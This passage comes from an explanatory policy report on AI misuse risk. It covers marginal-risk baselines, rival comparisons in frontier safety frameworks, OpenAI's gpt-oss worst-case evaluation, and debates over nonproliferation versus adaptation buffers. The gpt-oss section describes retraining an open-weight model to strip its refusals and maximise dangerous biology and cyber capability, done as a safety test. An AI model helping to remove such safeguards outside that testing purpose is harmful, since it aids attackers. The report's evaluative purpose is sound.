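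The first step is hard because developers struggle to classify even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's closed model, a company may have to rely on published test results that were obtained with different methods or that exaggerate the model's abilities. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

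The second step has the opposite problem, because a company may underestimate a rival's safeguards. Developers keep some protections secret, and an outsider who only sees a model's answers may miss others, such as checks made before release. Two companies can also use different techniques to similar effect. Williams and colleagues suspect that developers lack rigorous ways of evaluating their own safeguards, and so are unlikely to judge anyone else's reliably. A company under commercial pressure to relax its rules also has a reason to overrate its own protections and underrate its rival's.

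In late 2026, companies were far from being able to check how their risks compared with competitors'. OpenAI complained that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, InfoCom reports. It proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of a common capability scale. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

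Both steps are much easier for an open-weight model. Anyone with enough computing power can run the same tests on it as on their own model and try to remove any safeguards it has. A company that wanted to lower its safeguards because of an open-weight model could therefore produce good evidence for the first two steps. It would still have to show that attackers would use the open model anyway.

### Attackers who would not switch

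For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk to stay the same: attackers must know about the rival's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

The earlier example of a hundred attempts a year shows how much the first two matter. One attempt succeeds without a model, and five succeed if everyone has one. Now suppose a rival's model with no safeguards gives this help, while a better-known company offers an equally capable model with filters that work perfectly. If *N* people make an attempt each year, and a share *s* of them know about the rival's model and can use it, removing the filters adds

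*N* × (1 − *s*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

successful attacks a year. Here *p*₁ is the chance of success with a model and *p*₀ the chance without one. The formula assumes that everyone would use the well-known model once its filters were gone.

If all 100 attackers already use the rival's model, *s* = 1 and removing the filters adds no successes. If only 60 do, removing the filters adds 100 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 1.6 successes, and the total rises from 3.4 to 5. If the authorities tolerate one extra success a year, the company can remove its filters only when at least three quarters of attackers can already use the rival's model. A company has no obvious way to measure that share.

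The third condition raises the risk further. A model that plans experiments well might complement one that is better at finding mistakes. Suppose people who use both have a 7% chance of success. After the company removes its filters, the 60 people who can use both succeed 4.2 times a year and the other 40 succeed twice. The total of 6.2 is nearly double the original 3.4, even though neither model is better than the other on its own.

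An expert team can usually find and run the best open-weight model. A novice may have heard of only one or two AI products and may not know how to run a large model on rented computers. So the share *s* is probably lowest among the people whom the biological thresholds for novices are meant to stop. It should rise as small open-weight models improve and become easier to use, which would make a company's filters less important but never quite useless.

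### The least careful developer

Even accurate assessments could lower standards. Williams and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against their competitors, the least responsible developer sets the baseline for all of them. A single release without safeguards could lead several companies to relax theirs at about the same time.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer only slightly limits how far it can weaken its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and the rival's block 20. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they blocked only 25 and still be more protective. If the rival's model has no filters, almost any filter would meet the promise. The main limit is OpenAI's promise not to increase overall risk meaningfully, but the company hasn't defined how large an increase would be meaningful.

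A second company with a similar clause could then make the same calculation. It might find that many attackers already had access to two poorly protected models, so its own safeguards prevented even less than OpenAI's had. The decision would look better justified for each company that followed.

### Ten releases of two points each

Total risk can rise in this way even if no company lowers a safeguard, as long as each company measures its new model against the latest one available.

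Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI. Developers then release ten models in succession without effective safeguards, and each model adds 2 percentage points to that chance. Every developer follows a rule that allows a release if the new model adds no more than 3 points over its predecessor.

| Model | Attacker's chance of success | Added to the previous model | Added to the situation without AI |
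|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Fifth | 11% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Tenth | 21% | 2 points | 20 points |

Every model passes the 3-point limit because it is measured against a post-AI baseline, which rises by 2 points with each release. Yet the attacker's chance of success has risen by 20 points in total, so a hundred attempts a year would produce 21 successes instead of 1. Against a pre-AI baseline, the second model would already have failed.

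A company can also easily get around the rule by releasing a model in stages. If its next model would add 4 points, it can first release a version that adds 2 and then release the full model a few months later, and both releases will pass. The company may do this without intending to evade the rule, since developers often release improvements in small steps.

Measuring each increase as a percentage of the attacker's previous chance would hide the trend further. The first model triples that chance, from 1% to 3%. The tenth raises it from 19% to 21%, a relative increase of only about 10%, although it causes just as many extra attacks. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend stating such increases in absolute terms. They note that 5% more heart attack deaths would be far worse than 5% more shark attack deaths.

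An explicit limit on total risk would make the rise visible. But all twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a defined limit, nobody in the example would have to stop at any agreed point between 1% and 21%.

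### What a fixed baseline gets wrong

A developer deciding whether to release the tenth model can reasonably object to the pre-AI baseline. The ninth model is already available and gives attackers a 19% chance of success. Releasing the tenth would raise that chance to 21%, so withholding it would prevent two successful attacks a year. Measured against the pre-AI baseline, the tenth model adds 20 percentage points, ten times the increase that withholding it would prevent.

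The Frontier Model Forum warns that a developer that keeps to a fixed standard may fall behind rivals that use weaker safeguards. It doubts that companies can sustain such standards without industry-wide rules or agreements between countries.

The objection is right about the tenth release taken alone, but it does not justify the rule that allowed all ten. If every developer had measured from the pre-AI baseline, the second model would have been released only with effective safeguards, and the attacker's chance would have stayed at 3%. Each developer gains by measuring from the latest model when the others do the same, but everyone would be safer if they all used the pre-AI baseline. Anthropic described this collective action problem in February. It is a good argument for common rules, but a weaker one for each company adjusting its own rules to match the others.

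A developer can avoid some of the confusion by reporting both figures. With the tenth model, attackers are 2 points more likely to succeed than with what they can already get, and 20 points more likely than before AI. The first figure helps the developer decide whether withholding this model is justified. A government can use the second to judge how much stronger its defences need to be. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. Alaga and Chen also want developers to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

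Preparation has to start early if the models are open-weight. Once nine of them are in circulation, no developer can bring the attacker's chance back to 1% by withholding the tenth. Some other defence, such as screening DNA orders, would have to reduce it.

Frameworks can also use one baseline to classify models and another to set safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic combined a fixed 2023 baseline for capability thresholds with a clause that compared its safeguards with those of current competitors. OpenAI's framework still pairs its 2021 baseline with such a clause. This combination keeps a dangerous model from dropping out of the High category just because other models have caught up. However, the category matters only because of the safeguards it requires, and the company can still weaken those.

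### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

OpenAI used both kinds of comparison in August 2025, when it published the parameters of its gpt-oss models. It expected some people to try to remove the models' refusals, so its researchers estimated the worst case by retraining the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable at biology and cyberattack as a well-equipped attacker could make it.

OpenAI first compared the retrained model with its own High threshold. The model fell short of o3, a closed model that was also below High, and the company's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either. This test is absolute because the result doesn't depend on what other companies had released.

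OpenAI's second comparison was with open-weight models that were already available. It reported that the best of these scored close to the retrained gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests, even without similar retraining. The company concluded that its release might slightly increase the biological capability of open models but would not advance it substantially.

OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss retrained to be as dangerous as possible with other open models that had not been retrained. An attacker could retrain those models too, and they would probably then do better. This cautious method therefore probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

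The second comparison alone would still have been a poor reason to publish the model. "Slightly more capable than existing open models" describes each of the ten releases in the example above. The next developer could include gpt-oss in its baseline, add a little more capability, and reach the same conclusion. The first comparison made the decision defensible, because a model below High lacks the capability that the threshold is meant to catch, whichever models came before it. How reassuring this is depends on whether OpenAI was right to place o3 below High. It also depends on whether its researchers found the best ways to retrain gpt-oss, because outsiders who find better ones can apply them to the copies already in circulation.

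Because gpt-oss was below High, OpenAI didn't need its clause on competitors. A future open-weight model might reach High when equally capable ones are already available. OpenAI could then argue that one more would add little risk, but the clause would still require safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That would be difficult to promise for a model whose users can remove its safeguards. With a closed model, OpenAI could at least restore the filters if its assessment was wrong.

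## Two proposals for a capability that will spread

Once a model's parameters are public, nobody can restore its filters. A government that fears a fixed level of capability can therefore try to keep models at that level away from malicious people, or prepare society for when such people have them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued for keeping the models away from them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, replied soon afterwards that governments should mainly prepare society.

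### Keeping dangerous models out of reach

Hendrycks and colleagues want policy to depend on three capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. These are absolute thresholds because they don't depend on what other models can do. Toner also worries about fixed levels of capability, such as the ability to help a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. The two sides agree on the kind of threshold but disagree about which policy would work.

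The proposal starts with governments tracking where advanced AI chips are, using sales records, tamper-evident cameras and features that report a chip's location. One suggested measure of success is the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown.

Developers would also guard their models' parameters against theft. They would limit each employee's access, watch for insiders who might leak a model, and tell other developers about people they had fired as serious security risks. Countries would agree never to publish the parameters of a model as capable as an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states could accept such a rule because terrorists threaten all of them, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. Brookings has published essays by American and Chinese members of a joint dialogue on whether the two countries could coordinate against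 misuse by terrorists.

The last part of the proposal covers models that people use through a developer's servers. Filters would block dangerous requests, and identity checks would let verified virologists get help that new anonymous users could not. Governments would test these safeguards before release. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licences, because good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up. They don't expect any single measure to stop all misuse, so they combine several that can each catch what the others miss.

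### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner accepts that AI may make massively harmful attacks easier, that somebody will attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably prevent them. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as concluding that the only answer is to prevent the models' spread indefinitely, and she rejects that conclusion.

Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced systems are at the time. A government might pursue one to learn how fast AI is progressing, and can do so by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. The cost of reaching that level keeps falling (the access effect), so a government has to watch more people every year.

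Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium and less enrichment each year. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the few plants able to enrich it. Eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear technology has not developed this way, which is partly why controls on it have worked as well as they have.

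The same thing happens to each part of the proposal when the target is a fixed capability:

| Measure | What it denies an attacker | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Enough computing power to train or run the model | A few ordinary chips are enough |
| Protecting parameters | A stolen copy of the model | Another developer publishes an equally capable one |
| Filters and identity checks | Help from a model on the developer's servers | The attacker can run an equally capable model at home |

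Chip tracking soon stops working against attackers who only want to run a model. Toner writes that a capability that first needs a world-class cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's later estimate for general ability is shorter, at 6 to 12 months. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* similarly concludes that an approach modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer sufficient once capable models run on local hardware.

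Chip controls are more promising when the target is frontier models. Training a leading model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are much harder to hide than eight in a basement. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Toner said export controls should be judged by what the buyer will do instead. A country that can't buy your light bulbs, for example, will buy someone else's. She thought limiting large accumulations of the most advanced chips was a reasonable way to slow another country's most advanced AI, but an odd way to keep AI out of its drones, which use much smaller chips.

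Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people and does not apply it to the danger that humans lose control of AI systems. She is much less confident that adaptation would work there, because societies have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools but none of living with machines more capable than humans.

### How an adaptation buffer works

Toner instead proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when people can tell what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, perhaps from a forecast or from tests on an earlier model. If nobody foresees the capability, the buffer begins only when someone demonstrates it.

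Next, a developer finishes the first model with the capability and keeps its parameters private. Defenders can now study the capability directly. The buffer ends when the capability becomes widely available without working safeguards, most likely because someone releases an equally capable open-weight model.

If *W* is the warning before the first capable model and *L* is the lag before the capability spreads, both in months, the buffer lasts

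*W* + *L* months

If forecasters give 6 months' warning, the buffer lasts 10 months with a 4-month lag and 18 months with a 12-month lag. Most measured lags for open-weight models fall between 4 and 10 months, so 12 is a generous figure for a capability that is unusually hard to copy.

The date the buffer closes depends on the attacker. A well-funded group can rent computers and run a large open-weight model as soon as it is published, while someone with a single gaming card has to wait for a smaller one. The earlier date matters more for a pathogen that needs to be released only once. The buffer can also close sooner if someone steals the first model's parameters. If a new technique gives the capability to models that are already public, the second part of the buffer, *L*, is zero, and defenders have only whatever warning they received.

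In the spring of 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. If open-weight models caught up with Claude Opus 4 in biology by the spring or summer of 2026, that buffer lasted about 12 to 15 months and has closed. It may still be open if these models lag further behind in biology than in general ability.

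### Making the buffer longer

One way to lengthen a buffer is to delay the spread of the capability. Toner supports limited restrictions for this purpose, including the current practice in which leading developers keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, she finds that many want something similar, such as a one- or two-year delay before open releases.

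A delay works only if enough developers join it. Suppose three developers would publish equally capable open-weight models 4, 6 and 9 months after the first private one. If only the first developer waits an extra year, the capability spreads in month 6 instead of month 4, because the second developer publishes then, and the buffer grows from 10 months to 12. If all three wait an extra year, the buffer grows to 22 months.

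Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by starting it earlier, and it doesn't require rivals to agree. Bernardi and colleagues list several sources of early information, including reports on large training runs, tests before release, and gradual releases that let a developer watch how people use a model. Uplift trials can also help if their results arrive quickly. Hong and colleagues took six months to publish theirs, which would use up the whole warning period in the example.

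A false alarm does less harm under Toner's approach than under strict controls. If forecasters wrongly predict a dangerous capability, a ban on open models will have needlessly kept useful tools from honest people, while the extra respirators and better disease monitoring from Toner's approach would still help in a natural epidemic.

### What can be ready in 10 to 18 months

For biology, Toner suggests defences such as screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, and factories that can quickly expand vaccine production. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't a biosecurity specialist. She doesn't estimate how long each would take, though past efforts give some idea.

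President Biden ordered a framework for DNA screening in October 2023, and the White House published it in April 2024. It required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in April 2025, 18 months after the order. Officials planned to extend the checks to shorter pieces of DNA in October 2026, three years after the order. But in May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework. Even on the original schedule, waiting for the first requirement would have used up the longest buffer in the example, and the requirement would not have applied to an attacker spending private money.

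Manufacturers of protective equipment can move faster. The American company 3M said in March 2020 that it had doubled its worldwide output of N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, in about two months. Stockpiling them took far longer, for reasons that had little to do with manufacturing. The United States distributed about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later.

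The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised after 11 months, but reaching people took longer. About half the world's population had received a dose by November 2021, after 22 months, but fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had. If attackers use a new virus, work on a vaccine can't begin until someone has identified the virus. A government can use the buffer to build the capacity to respond, but factories take time. Moderna and the British government completed an agreement for a vaccine factory in December 2022, and it opened in 2025.

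| Defence | Time taken or planned | Ready within 10 months? | Ready within 18 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More respirators from an existing maker | About 2 months to double output | Yes | Yes |
| American screening rule for federally funded buyers | 18 months | No | Just |
| American screening of shorter DNA sequences | 36 months, as planned | No | No |
| A new vaccine factory | More than 2 years | No | No |

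These are single cases, and a government in a hurry might do better. The COVID-19 vaccines themselves arrived much faster than vaccines usually had. But a country that waits for a clear warning will probably have little besides masks ready in time. Work on factories, monitoring systems and screening laws has to start before anyone can name the model that will make them necessary.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, works out possible responses, then puts the chosen ones into practice and measures whether they work. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Knowing the answer often isn't enough. Effective measures against smoking, for example, took decades to introduce after people widely understood the harm. A response may stall because the relevant organisations don't share an understanding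 of the problem, lack money or staff, or depend on other countries to act too.

In one case they cite, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H acted early by funding work to harden infrastructure against cyberattack, because the agencies expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread. That is how a buffer is supposed to work, but the slow repairs after Project Glasswing suggest that money for finding flaws may not be enough.

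### When the buffer is too short

Suppose a defence takes *D* months to prepare and the buffer lasts *B* months. People are exposed for *D* − *B* months, or not at all if the defence is ready before the buffer ends. If the defence takes 18 months and the buffer lasts 10, people are exposed for 8 months. If widespread access to the model would cause four extra successful attacks a year, as in the earlier invented example, there would be about 2.7 extra attacks in those 8 months.

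Delaying the spread of the capability by six months would cut the exposure to two months and the expected number of attacks to 0.7. This is a good argument for limited restrictions, even ones that delay the spread by only a few months. An eight-month delay would remove the exposure completely. Further delay would bring no extra benefit from this defence, so restrictions of this kind have a natural end date.

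If no defence is coming, lifting the restriction never becomes safe, and each additional month of it prevents as much harm as the month before. Bostrom's easy nukes are the extreme case. Some engineered pathogens might come close, if they spread faster than people could make and distribute a vaccine. An indefinite policy like the one Toner criticises makes the most sense here, because the only useful thing to do with the buffer is extend it.

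Her objection still applies, because the absence of a defence doesn't make a model any harder to train or copy. The restriction would keep weakening while the need for it stayed the same. Toner admits that her own approach could also fail. She thinks our chances are poor if AI advances very fast and society faces several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

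A government in that position would do better to control something that attackers won't need less of as models improve. An attacker with perfect instructions still needs biological materials, equipment and somewhere to work. These are closer to uranium than chips are, but the comparison is imperfect because making DNA is also getting cheaper.

Developers could also decline to build the capability, for example by training a model to lose its knowledge of virology. Students and scientists would lose a useful tool, and the decision would protect people only as long as every other capable developer did the same.

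### How far restrictions would have to go

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University continued the dispute in 2026 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action against companies' products. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

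The ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose on open-weight models with expert virology skills would have the first two features, since it would act before any attack and restrict developers and honest users rather than attackers. It need not have the third, because a legislature could pass it. The lack of a demonstrated harm is a weaker objection here than usual, because they are right that nobody can recall a published model after an attack. Tests showing that amateurs can make a dangerous biological agent with a model's help would provide strong evidence before anyone is killed.

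Enforcement is the more serious difficulty. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, and was workable only because nuclear weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck. They expect that a government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit access to models on companies' own servers. It might also control what researchers can publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of strong restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

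Hendrycks and colleagues reject licences for safeguards and would restrict open weights only for models with catastrophic capabilities. The problem is that a fixed threshold covers more developers each year, as Bernardi and colleagues expected of any control set at an absolute level. A rule against publishing the weights of a model with expert-level virology skills might bind a handful of companies at first, and later any laboratory or hobbyist able to train such a model.

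Kapoor and Narayanan also point to earlier attempts to restrict dangerous information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The final law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

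These cases are a reason to be wary of broad bans, but they are little evidence about a capability that could kill millions, because a homemade bomb can destroy a building but doesn't spread from one city to the next.

Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent from cybersecurity is closer. Automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and defenders use them routinely. They admit that earlier changes like this were painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. Society could recover and learn from those attacks, but it may not get the same chance to learn from an epidemic.

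The two authors estimate that what the public can use trails the frontier by "at most a few months", which is at the short end of the measured lags. They conclude that resilience should be the urgent priority. A few months can still be valuable when a defence is nearly ready, as in the example of the six-month delay. They partly accept this, since they think pre-release tests could give defenders more time and restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They object to restriction as the main defence because a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo it, and the results would be worse if nobody had prepared.

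One reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, replied that temporary nonproliferation measures might be needed very soon, or even already, citing Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example. The reader also expected some adaptation periods to be very challenging. Project Glasswing was a limited restriction of the kind Toner supports, with a plan for using the time it gained.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies also need help. They suspect that governments neglect this work because it takes laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Restrictions are quicker to announce, but when a capability gets cheaper every year, they mainly give governments time to do the slower work, and they only delay the same attack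 if that work never starts.
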